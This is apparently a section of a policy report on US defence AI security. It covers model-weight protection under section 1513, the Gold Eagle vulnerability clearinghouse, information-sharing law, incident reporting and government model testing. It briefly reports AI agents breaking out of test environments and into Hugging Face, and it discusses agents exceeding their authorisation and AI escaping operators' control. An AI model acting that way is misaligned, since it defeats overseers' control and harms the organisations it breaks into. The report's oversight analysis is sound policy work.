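| Controlled Pentagon documents | Covered | Exposure of data is a listed risk | Not the main subject |
| Weights of the contracted model | Normally outside | Covered | Advice only |
| Training code for both models | Normally outside | Covered | Advice only |
| Weights of the unreleased model | Outside | Outside | Advice only |

When the Pentagon's model shares a cluster with a stronger, unreleased model, the security required for the first also gives the second some protection. Guards at the data centre, checks on administrators and network monitoring would help to protect both. But the developer could reduce its costs by moving the Pentagon's model to a small, separate group of machines and applying the strict rules only there. The Pentagon's model would probably be safer, while the unreleased model would have only the security the company chose for it. Stricter rules would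 make this separation more attractive to the developer.

The Pentagon still has a reason to care about the developer's unreleased model while it shares a cluster with the contracted one. An agent under test might break out of its environment, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face case, and reach the contracted model or its data. The Pentagon could justify requiring strong separation between the two models under section 1513, which lists tampering with the contracted model as a risk. It would have more trouble requiring the developer to protect the unreleased weights for their own sake, because Congress told it to tailor the rules narrowly to covered technology.

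It is also unclear when the Pentagon has "acquired" a system, because Section 1513 does not define the word. A copy installed on a military network clearly counts. If the Pentagon only pays for access to a model on the company's computers, the company could argue that it sold a service and kept the system. That reading would defeat much of the section's purpose, because Congress expressly included contractors that host AI. Contract rules should still state that paid access counts.

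If the Pentagon later bought the unreleased model, the requirements would cover its weights only from then on. A spy might already have had months to copy them, and applying the requirements afterwards would not undo the theft.

Section 1634 of the Senate bill would require some contractors to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of "any" AI model or weights. It would apply to contractors with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI business that either spent $1 billion or more on AI research and development over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would provide this information in their bids, then certify every 90 days that it remained accurate. On a plain reading, "any" includes unreleased models, so the Pentagon could consider how well a developer protects them before signing a contract. The reporting requirement itself would not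 set a minimum level of protection.

### How much delay security is worth

The Secretary of Defense must consider the country's technological leadership as well as the department's own interests when weighing security against slower AI development. As far as feasible, the Pentagon must also design the requirements so that it can compare competing demands openly. Congress gave no formula for this, and security and delay are hard to measure in the same units. A month's delay is easy to see, but a prevented theft leaves no record and a successful one may go unnoticed.

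Supporters of strict protection include the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which counted section 1513 among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. The technical case, much of which comes from RAND's work, is that ordinary commercial security is not built to stop a state that has made one company's model weights a priority target. The economic case is that a developer pays the whole cost of better security but bears only part of the loss if a hostile military obtains its model. Left to itself, the developer will probably spend less on security than would be best for the country. A contract can correct this by making protection a condition of sale.

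Such conditions could also influence companies with no defence business. Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon's buying power to affect AI security in the general market, and perhaps to set an informal industry standard. This is plausible for measures that a developer installs once for all its customers, such as better control over administrators, but less likely for costly measures that it can confine to a separate military system.

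Powerful officials in the executive branch favour speed. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly is a greater danger than imperfect alignment. They doubt that a department with this view will give security its full weight, and want Congress to examine the trade-off closely. They also describe a presidential memorandum of 5 June that gave Hegseth and intelligence officials 120 days to review their purchasing processes so that the most advanced models could enter service quickly.

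The January memo is imperfect evidence about the section 1513 framework. Alignment concerns whether a model does what its operators intend, and an official could accept some risk there while insisting on strong protection against spies. The September instruction on software also shows that the department accepts some delay for security, since it requires a person to review AI-generated changes to critical functions. Basumallik and her colleagues have stronger support for their claims about the general direction of the department's priorities than for claims about any particular security control.

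The House Armed Services Committee has also backed faster deployment. On 4 June it approved, by 44 votes to 12, a fiscal 2027 bill that keeps its subcommittee's rapid deployment framework, which covers security authorisation as well, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Officials can save months without dropping any security controls if they accept evidence from an earlier assessment. The danger is that they will put meeting an approval deadline ahead of judging correctly whether a system is secure.

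The history of CMMC is the best evidence for critics of heavy requirements. Congress first provided for the scheme in the defence law for fiscal 2020, but the Pentagon finalised it only in autumn 2025. Crowell & Moring observed that many contractors were still unprepared. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would offer small firms and newcomers grants of up to $100,000 each towards the cost of Level 2 assessments, with $50 million available in total, enough for 500 grants of the maximum size. A frontier developer can afford an assessment without help, but a start-up that builds a specialised military model on top of a larger one may not be able to, so strict tiers could leave the Pentagon with fewer suppliers.

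An AI framework need not take as long as CMMC did. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract language on "unbiased" AI, ten months after the White House budget office published its own requirements, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. The terms extend to subcontractors and give a company 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. Officials may adjust the language to the risk of a purchase. This was easier than setting security requirements, since a company can supply documents about a model much sooner than it can rebuild a data centre. Still, the Pentagon could use standard contract language to introduce basic protections for model weights now and leave the most demanding tier for a later rule.

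Much of the disagreement over the burden of security rules depends on where the Pentagon draws the boundary around a system. Applying the strictest rules to a developer's entire research operation could slow work unrelated to defence, and a contract worth up to $200 million may not persuade a large company to accept that. Applying them only to the machines that hold the Pentagon's model causes a modest delay but may leave the developer's best model exposed. The narrow boundary is the better starting point for procurement rules because Congress gave the Pentagon clear authority over what it buys. Protecting unreleased models would then require a general law or a separate agreement with the developers.

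Section 1627 of the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would standardise boundaries inside the Pentagon so that a new system could rely on controls that officials had already approved for its host, without repeat testing. The department's chief information officer would have until October 2027 to update the guidance, and existing programmes until October 2030 to comply. This could save a lot of repeated work for AI, because many models may run in the same secure data centre. However, a weakness that assessors missed in the data centre would affect every system that relied on the original approval.

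### The proposed standards for AI agents

Section 1513 bases the strength of protection on the harm that theft or tampering could cause, so it is poorly suited to agents that exceed their authorisation. Congress did not list this problem, but the Pentagon could include it because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of AI security.

Section 1642 of the Senate's fiscal 2027 bill concerns security standards and a framework for Department of Defense AI agents. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary, the Secretary would have to develop "authoritative security standards and guidance" for agents across the department. Section 1641 would establish a department-wide system for using agents "at scale and speed".

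Considering the provisions together makes sense only if the standards are ready in time to influence the system, because permissions are much easier to design at the start than to restrict once thousands of staff rely on their agents. Useful standards would need to specify whether each agent has its own identity or uses its user's, which actions need human approval, what the agent records about its work and who can shut it down. They would also have to limit what an agent can do after reading untrusted material. NIST's planned overlays for single and multiple agents would be an obvious source for these controls, and using them would keep the Pentagon's requirements close to those that commercial suppliers meet elsewhere.

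The September instruction on software already contains part of such a standard. It treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires reviewers to check it for security flaws and logical errors before adding it to a program. This review works when an agent proposes a change and waits for approval, but it gives much less protection when an agent acts on a live system, because the damage may be complete before anyone reads the log.

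These agent provisions are not law. The Senate committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. On 14 July the full Senate voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. The House passed its own version by 219 to 206 on 22 July, MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported. The House bill's incident reporting programme could help officials learn how agents fail, but it would not give developers guidance on building safe ones.

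The title of the agent standards suggests that, if they became law, they would apply to the Pentagon's own agents. They would probably not cover a company's agents working on the company's computers, such as those that broke into Hugging Face.

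## How AI companies and defence agencies share vulnerabilities and incidents

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, while an incident is something that has already gone wrong. Companies usually find vulnerabilities easier to report, especially in someone else's software, because an incident report can amount to an admission of fault. In July 2026, the United States launched a clearinghouse to handle the large number of vulnerabilities that AI models now find. In November, officials were still discussing national standards for reporting AI incidents.

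### The June order and the coordination group

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks, hospitals and power companies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, requires the clearinghouse to coordinate software scanning so that participants don't interfere with each other. It must also find and confirm flaws, decide which to fix first and coordinate patch distribution. Companies take part voluntarily.

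The Secretary of the Treasury leads the work on the clearinghouse but must consult the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy at the White House. He must also consult the Secretary of Defense, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the civilian cyber agency. The Pentagon can therefore offer advice and intelligence, but the order gives it no power to set the clearinghouse's priorities. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* noted that the Treasury's public statements suggest an early emphasis on financial institutions. The order does not mention the defence industrial base by name, but US policy counts it as critical infrastructure, so weapon makers could presumably join.

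The order also set other tasks, with deadlines that ran from the day Trump signed it.

| Task | Who leads | Due in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July |
| Prioritise the defence of the Pentagon's own systems | Secretary of Defense | 2 July |
| Issue directives on defending civilian federal systems and widen access to defensive AI tools | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | 2 July |
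| Form the clearinghouse | Secretary of the Treasury | 2 July |
| Look for grant money for AI vulnerability detection | White House budget office | 2 July |
| Expand the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August |
| Create a classified test of models' cyber skills and a voluntary scheme for early government access | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August |

Under the final task, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The defence law has no technical threshold, and this designation is the closest the government has come to one, although the tests behind it are classified. Developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that the scheme does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

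The White House announced the clearinghouse as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. A commentary in CyberScoop had already warned that haste might produce something that "looks like a clearinghouse, but functions like a committee", collecting information and then stalling at the hard part. The White House (2026) claimed at launch that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities using the government's existing powers and resources, but gave no figures for reports received or flaws fixed.

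The statement credits "open-source software partners" and critical infrastructure companies but names none of them. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the group also included developers of open-source AI models, again without naming any, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*. These developers supply tools for finding flaws, while open-source software maintainers have to repair much of the vulnerable code. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) names only one developer, Anthropic, as an expected participant. Without a public list, a company deciding whether to report a flaw cannot easily tell which rivals might see it.

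### The path of one vulnerability

Suppose a security company's AI model finds a flaw in a file-transfer program that banks use and that also runs on a Pentagon network.

Ideally, the clearinghouse would have influenced which software the model searched. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the aim is to spread vulnerability hunters and their AI tools across as much software as possible, because several teams examining the same program waste time. Neither the order nor the launch statement explains who divides up the work. Participation is voluntary, so the security company can scan whatever software it chooses.

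The company then submits a report. Gold Eagle relies on the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a platform run by the government and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where anyone can report a flaw. Its replacement was due to open on 17 September. According to *VINCE-NT Launching Soon*, a notice from the institute's coordination centre (CERT/CC), anyone who wants CISA to act on a report must use the new platform after 17 November. People can still contact CERT/CC through the old platform, so a reporter who misses the change could send details of a serious flaw to the wrong place.

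Next, someone has to check that the flaw is real and that nobody has already reported it. CISA and the Treasury have built a software tool, also called Gold Eagle, that takes in reports, validates them and removes duplicates, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. A report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure then opens a case in VINCE. The tool matters because several companies may use similar models to examine the same popular program and report the same flaw in different words. But if the tool mistook two similar flaws for one, the program's owner might repair the first and leave the second open. The order sets no time limit for this check and gives reporters no way to appeal if the tool rejects their findings.

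Once a case is open, CISA contacts the program's owner. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* has five steps, starting with the collection of reports. The agency tries to publish at the same time as the owner and the reporter, so users learn about the flaw and the remedy together. The process is harder to follow when the owner is a few volunteers who maintain an open-source program. Jack Cable, a former CISA employee who runs a company that secures AI-written code, told a House hearing in June that AI-driven discovery would hit open-source software hardest.

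The owner must then write a patch, but the clearinghouse cannot compel it to do so. SC Media described Gold Eagle as mainly a way to coordinate repairs. Patching is probably the main bottleneck in the system. Cable testified that Anthropic had disclosed 1,500 vulnerabilities found with Mythos and that only 6 per cent had been fixed, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. Some of the reports may have been recent, and Cable's company sells a way to prevent flaws instead of patching them, but most of the flaws would remain open even if the rate had since tripled.

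If owners can repair only one flaw in ten, a good ranking of flaws is more useful than a faster search for them. The experts in Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought that the government had oversold Gold Eagle but that the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. To rank the file-transfer flaw well, the clearinghouse would need to know that the program runs on a military network, and the Pentagon may not want to share that with a body that includes private companies.

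The documents are least clear about how the Pentagon would learn of the flaw. Trump's order directs the Secretary of Defense to prioritise defending the department's systems, but that instruction does not mention the clearinghouse. The White House has promised "prioritized and actionable" information to defenders across the federal government, which ought to include the military. Neither document identifies the office that would receive the warning, sets a deadline for sending it, or specifies whether the Pentagon could receive it before the public does. An early warning would let Pentagon staff disconnect the program or watch it for signs of attack, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely.

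The Pentagon also has its own channel for outsiders who find flaws in its networks, and a separate one for the defence industrial base. *Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, from the department's Cyber Crime Center (DC3), describes both. A researcher who noticed the file-transfer flaw on a military website might report it to the Pentagon, while the security company reported the same flaw to CISA. The order does not provide for matching the two reports.

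### The risks of a central store

The clearinghouse holds details of flaws that attackers could still use before owners patch them. A spy who broke into it would find vulnerabilities that the government had already confirmed and ranked by importance. Trump's order requires safeguards on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk for unreleased AI models, but has no equivalent requirement for the clearinghouse. SC Media reported that officials had not explained at launch how sensitive data would be protected. Two weeks later, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) said key questions about the initiative were still open.

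The NSA's involvement raises a different concern, because the agency could use an unpatched flaw for spying. The order does not address whether the NSA could ask for a delay in telling the software's owner. A rule against such delays, or at least a published procedure for deciding when to allow them, would make foreign and American software companies more willing to report.

Some critics would prefer to have no government clearinghouse. Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) argued that state management encourages groupthink and regulatory capture, in which powerful companies bend the rules in their favour, and exposes proprietary algorithms and weights to officials. It preferred responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the owner directly under widely accepted norms. Its example was Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations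 access to models such as Mythos for defensive work.

A decentralised system has no single store of vulnerabilities to steal and doesn't need to wait for an agency. However, nobody in it can see all the duplicate reports, and Cable's figures suggest that private disclosure of Mythos's findings ran into the same shortage of repairs. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, pointed out that Gold Eagle does not replace existing disclosure programmes or the rules for reporting cyber incidents. A developer can still report directly to a software owner it knows and use the clearinghouse for other findings.

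Trust may depend on how officials treat developers in other dealings. The Record reported that, shortly before the launch, the administration forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, then relaxed the order weeks later. After that, a developer might readily report a flaw in someone else's program but hesitate to volunteer evidence of a danger in its own model.

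### The law that protects companies when they share

The legal basis for much of this exchange is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It doesn't require companies to share anything. It removes several reasons for their lawyers to object, which Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) summarised:

- Companies that exchange cybersecurity information with each other do not face antitrust liability for doing so.
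- They have protection from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems for security purposes.
- They have similar protection if they disclose personal information related to a threat.
- The public cannot obtain the shared information through freedom of information laws.
- Sharing does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.
- Federal agencies may use the information only for cybersecurity purposes.

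The restriction on federal use partly addresses the concern about the NSA, although its effect depends on how broadly officials read "cybersecurity purposes". The protection for monitoring matters because, as CNA explained, some defensive monitoring might otherwise break wiretapping or surveillance rules.

In the file-transfer example, the security company could send CISA a description of the flaw and network records showing an attacker using it. The law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", and this material should qualify if the company follows the statute's conditions. An AI developer would find it harder to qualify for protection when explaining how its training methods produced a misbehaving agent. Such details may be essential for preventing a repeat, but they look more like research than a threat indicator.

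Congress originally gave the law a ten-year life and has since renewed it for months at a time.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The original term ended and the law lapsed |
| 12 November 2025 | Congress restored it until 30 January 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | After another short lapse, Trump signed an extension to 30 September |
| September 2026 | Congress extended it again in a stopgap funding bill |

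The latest extension of the US cyber threat information-sharing law runs to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In mid-November Congress had not agreed on a replacement. Section 1706 of the House-passed defence bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the law through 2035, define AI in it and require the government to maintain the ability to share threat information in real time. Keeping the law in force after 11 December depended on Congress finishing negotiations over that bill or passing another stopgap.

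Most of the opposition comes from Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for homeland security. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that he wants any long renewal to address his concerns about free speech. On 1 November, 35 business associations wrote to congressional leaders in support of section 1706. Riley's *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* lists the Aerospace Industries Association among them, so the defence industry has joined banks and energy companies in supporting the section.

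An earlier letter from industry groups, sent in July, claimed that a lapse would put Gold Eagle "fundamentally at risk" and that the administration agreed. The groups want the law renewed, so they have a reason to stress the danger. The clearinghouse would stay open after a lapse because it rests on the president's order, but each company would have to decide whether to send reports without the usual protection, and cautious ones would probably wait. Congress made the February extension retroactive (Wiley Rein, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026) and could do so again, but a lawyer advising a company during the gap cannot count on that. Even a short delay in reporting is risky when models can exploit a flaw within hours.

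### The Latta amendment on antitrust

The 2015 law protects the sharing of information. AI developers may also want to act together, for example by postponing the release of models with the same dangerous ability, but competitors who agree to hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. At the June hearing, Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export controls.

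Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed a wider exemption in June 2026 as an amendment to the fiscal 2027 defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would let two or more companies share information or assistance about serious AI security risks, if they did so in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose. Assistance could include software, hardware, data and staff. Companies could also agree to delay or limit training, testing or releasing AI, if they first told the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main antitrust enforcers, about the risk and the planned restrictions. Latta submitted the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments the House may debate. It has no legal force unless Congress enacts it.

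His definition of a security risk goes well beyond ordinary cyber threats to include theft of model weights, large-scale distillation, poisoned data, help with offensive cyber weapons, and AI that escapes its operators' control. It also includes AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to such harms. A forum that relied on this exemption could deal with theft, AI-enabled attacks and containment together, which the 2015 law was not written for.

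If three developers discovered that their agents could all escape from the same widely used test environment, the 2015 law would probably let them share details of the flaw. They might also agree to suspend agent training for three weeks while the environment's maker fixed it. Latta's amendment would give them a defence if that agreement led to an antitrust claim, which the current law does not clearly do.

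The danger is that companies could use security as an excuse to restrict competition. Three leading developers might find a joint delay convenient if a smaller rival was about to catch up and needed access to their models. Latta included several checks:

- A company that claims the exemption must prove in court that it acted in good faith and for a permitted purpose.
- A company that receives information needs internal controls to limit its use for anything else.
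- The protection for exchanging information does not extend to price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts.
- The Attorney General or the FTC can ask a court to stop an arrangement that is unreasonably anticompetitive.

These checks are weaker for joint delays than for exchanges of information. The express ban on price-fixing and boycotts applies only to the exchanges. Companies must give notice before they begin a delay, but the text sets no minimum period, so officials might get only an hour's notice. The notices would also be exempt from public disclosure, which protects details of a danger that has not been fixed but prevents customers and smaller rivals from challenging the delay. A short waiting period, except in emergencies, and publication of the notice once the danger had passed would solve most of these problems.

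The amendment covers only antitrust law. A company could still face a claim for breaking a contract or disclosing personal data, so it would also need the 2015 law or a similar protection. The amendment exempts only dealings between private companies, and wouldn't require anyone to tell the Pentagon what they had found.

### Incident reporting inside the Pentagon

In the subcommittee text of May 2026, section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would require the Secretary of Defense to set up one programme for reporting, tracking and correcting AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. The programme would become a permanent part of military law if Congress enacted it, but the wording may change before then.

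Under the subcommittee's broad definition, an incident occurs when an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved limits or becomes materially less reliable in realistic conditions. The definition also covers near misses, in which the system behaves in a way that could foreseeably have caused serious harm. If an agent on a logistics network deleted maintenance records for a fleet of aircraft, that would count as an incident, and it could still count if a backup happened to save the records. Near misses are valuable because they are more common than disasters and people can study them before anyone gets hurt.

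A designated official would receive the reports, look for recurring failures and issue alerts. For each report, the official would decide whether it needed a response locally, within one programme or across the whole department. A department-wide case would require a written plan of correction, and someone would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before the system kept operating. This could mean suspending a model that thousands of people use. The text provides no waiver for a commander who needs the system urgently, so officials might be tempted to classify a serious case lower.

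The programme would emphasise learning over punishment, borrowing from established safety reporting schemes. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors at any level could report in good faith, and the Pentagon could not punish them on the basis of the report alone. It could still end a contract because of the failure that the report described. The protection covers only punishment by the Pentagon, so an engineer whose own employer retaliated would have to rely on other laws.

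The Secretary would have to require "prompt" reporting, but the subcommittee did not set a deadline in hours or specify who must report. Contractors "may" use the protected process, so the Pentagon would probably need to write a reporting duty into its contracts before it could compel a developer to report. The separate bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand sets fixed deadlines for large AI contractors. The two approaches could work together, with a fixed deadline for a short first notice and a slower, protected process for finding the cause.

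The programme must also include a way to quickly obtain logs, system data and information about the model. For a commercial model, the developer often holds the most useful records. If the Pentagon waits until an incident to ask for them, the company's lawyers may spend days deciding what to release, and some logs may no longer exist. Contracts should specify which records the developer keeps, for how long, and who can see them.

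Section 1512 of the same text makes incident reporting more pressing because it would aim to put new AI systems on the Pentagon's platforms within 30 days of their public release. Testers can catch some problems in that time, but others will appear only when staff use a model for real work, and incident reports would be the main way to learn about them. The Secretary would send Congress an unclassified report each year from 2027 to 2031, with a classified annex if necessary, showing how many incidents and vulnerabilities people had reported and what the department had done about them.

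The programme, like the Senate's proposed standards for agents, would probably not cover an agent that escaped during a developer's own tests, unless the test was part of work for the Pentagon. Yet the same model, or a closely related one, might already be running on a military network.

### The White House task force

A White House AI task force made up of presidential advisers has begun to look at incidents outside government. Its vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. At a meeting on 12 November 2026, Michael discussed progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, CNA reported. Members also considered how to encourage critical infrastructure operators to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without fear of legal consequences. An administration spokesperson gave this account, describing discussions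 and options but no finished standard.

The task force's advice could shape an executive order, but it cannot by itself protect a company from lawsuits. The administration could promise that federal agencies would not use a company's voluntary report to punish it, but customers could still sue and state officials could still investigate. Lasting protection against those risks would need an act of Congress, like the 2015 law.

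Legal protection would also solve only part of the problem. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI and other developers disclosed further breakouts by AI agents, often weeks or months after they occurred. According to CNA, they disclosed some only after independent researchers had discovered them. Some companies may have known and waited, perhaps on legal advice, and legal protection could persuade them to report sooner. Others may not have noticed the breakouts. They would need better monitoring of their own agents, and outside researchers would need some assurance that they could safely look for signs of a breakout and report it.

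These delays matter to a defence agency because an AI agent that has broken into one company may have left behind access to others, including military suppliers. A useful national standard would require developers to record when an incident began, when their staff noticed it and when they told the victim. Officials could then tell whether a late warning came from poor monitoring or from a decision to withhold it.

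## Joint exercises, model testing and research

Defence bodies and AI companies also hold exercises, test models and do research together. This work should eventually give defenders something they can use, such as a tool, a warning or a clearer rule. The AI Cyber Challenge, a research contest that ended in August 2025, has come closest, because anyone can now download the seven systems its finalists built. The Army's exercises have mostly led to plans. Much of the government's model testing is classified, so outsiders cannot easily judge its value. The newest research programme had no projects under way in late August 2026.

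### The Army's tabletop exercises

On 27 April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior technology and cybersecurity executives to the Pentagon for a half-day tabletop exercise on how AI could defend its networks. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an imagined crisis without operating real systems, so it can expose a missing tool or an unclear rule but cannot show that a product works.

Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) names 12 of the companies that took part. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services build or host AI models, while CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, Darktrace, Wiz and Veria Labs work mainly in cybersecurity. The other two are Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, and Mattermost Federal, which supplies messaging software. Two more companies asked to stay anonymous. Officials from US Cyber Command and Army Cyber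 Command also attended.

The scenario took place in 2027, Breaking Defense reported, when a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had escalated into a cyber war against US military networks. The adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously and to adapt faster than human defenders could respond, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). The Army asked the executives to work on two problems:

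- developing AI agents that improve cyber defence across all its networks;
- overcoming the weaknesses that come from old systems, mismatched networks and uneven modernisation.

The second problem limits what companies can do about the first. An agent that can isolate an infected computer on a modern network may be unable to do so, or even to read the logs, on a much older one. The Army, not the company selling the agent, has to decide whether to replace the old network.

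Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, wanted the executives to identify existing AI tools that could work at scale. This is faster than writing new requirements, but many of the participants sell such tools and so had a commercial interest in the answer. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, took away 19 points for reflection and improvement. None was a specific product, which suggests that the discussion went beyond selling. The Army reported the number of points but did not list them, so outsiders cannot check how many it has acted on.

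The exercise also examined policies that might slow the adoption of AI. Breaking Defense reported that the Army was developing a "risk continuum" policy on when AI agents could defend its networks with less human supervision. Pugh suggested that the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack in wartime than in peacetime. For example, an agent that suspected an intrusion might have to ask before disconnecting a supply server in peacetime but could act alone during a war. An enemy who knew this could fake an intrusion to trick the agent into cutting off the Army's own supplies. A sensible policy would therefore also consider how much damage a mistaken action could do and how quickly staff could reverse it.

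The Army intended to test promising tools in pilots within 30 to 90 days and to give successful ones to operational units soon afterwards. The 90 days, counted from the exercise, ended on 26 July. The Army's account names no pilot, supplier or budget, so it does not show that any tool is in use. To judge a pilot, outsiders would need to know which network it ran on and whether it stopped attacks that existing defences missed.

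Army Secretary Dan Driscoll hosted an earlier exercise with a wider scope in September 2025. It brought together about 15 chief executives, whose companies had a combined value of more than $15 trillion, and launched Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence). The project has three lines of work: a "model armory" to supply AI to troops in the field, agents that automate planning and budgeting, and AI for managing supply chains. None of these is specifically about cyber defence. The April exercise covered that subject but has produced less so far.

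### Government tests of new models

The NSA is the main defence participant in American testing of frontier models, through the classified test and voluntary early access in the June executive order. On the civilian side, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests AI models and works on standards. In July, NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation, which will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

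Keeping test material private helps prevent developers from training a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would make its score a poor guide to how it handles new problems. Classification also hides from foreign intelligence services which skills worry the government. However, it makes the results less useful to most defenders. A supplier's security team cannot prepare for a new kind of attack if only people with clearances know that a model can carry it out. Britain's AISI, by contrast, published its results for Claude Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a rough measure of the threat.

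If a model does poorly in the American tests, its developer decides whether to delay release, because the June order created no licensing power. Officials can still put pressure on a company by other means, as they did when they made Anthropic take models offline. The Pentagon also controls what it deploys, so its model assessment team could keep a model off military networks while the developer sold it to everyone else.

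Senator Mark Warner's proposed *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give the NSA's AI Security Center access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release. This would include the model's weights and the software needed to run it.

Access to the weights would allow much deeper tests than an ordinary online connection. Testers could retrain the model to remove its safeguards and see what it would do for someone who had stolen it. They could also run it on a classified network, where the developer would not see their questions. But the government would then hold another copy of the weights, which spies could try to steal. The NSA would need to protect that copy at least as well as the developer protects the original.

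Warner's bill would also set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST to decide which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. The NSA's director would choose at least one member. Others would come from CISA, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and NIST, and the board would also include outside experts, some of whom work for AI developers. Members would need top secret clearances and could not vote on matters that directly and materially benefited them or their employers. Having developers' employees on the board would give companies a formal role in defining the tests, which the existing order does not clearly provide.

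The 21 days would delay a release only if the developer had not already planned time for testing. This part of the bill would not let the NSA block a model because of its test findings. After testing, the agency would offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore. A developer that withheld access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day, but only after the Attorney General had given it seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over to the NSA.

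The proposed test-bed may be the most useful part for defenders. Operators of critical infrastructure, and the companies that make their software, could try an unreleased model on copies of their own systems. If the model found a way into a power company's control software, the company could begin repairs before the model was released to the public. Three weeks is a short time to repair industrial equipment, but it would be enough to restrict access to it or increase monitoring.

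The White House might instead leave more of this work to industry. Daws (2026) reported in October, in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may permit AI companies to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Companies know their models best, but they would be helping to set the standards for their own products. The arrangement would be more credible with independent testers who had the right to publish at least a summary of their findings.

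### The AI Cyber Challenge

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams had to build systems that could find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. A semifinal in August 2024 reduced the field from 42 teams to seven, and DARPA awarded each finalist $2 million (DARPA, 2024).

The organisers designed the final to resemble ordinary software maintenance, according to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study co-written by some of the finalists. For about 143 hours the systems received programs written in C and Java, and had to search either a whole program or only a recent change to it. The organisers had planted flaws in the code, most of them handmade variations on old ones, so that a language model could not simply recall the answer from its training data. Some programs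 contained no planted flaws and were included only so that the systems could look for unknown real ones.

The scoring rewarded repairs more than discoveries:

| What a system submitted | Points |
|---|---|
| An input that makes the program fail, as proof of a flaw | 1 to 2 |
| A patch that removes the flaw and keeps the program working | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether someone else's bug report is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
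| A bundle linking the findings about one flaw | −7 to 7 |

A last-minute answer earned half the points of a quick one. The organisers checked each patch against every team's proofs, which helps to catch patches that block one form of an attack but miss another. They were more lenient about false alarms. A team whose submissions were wrong half the time lost about 6 per cent of its score, whereas a volunteer maintainer might stop reading reports that were wrong that often.

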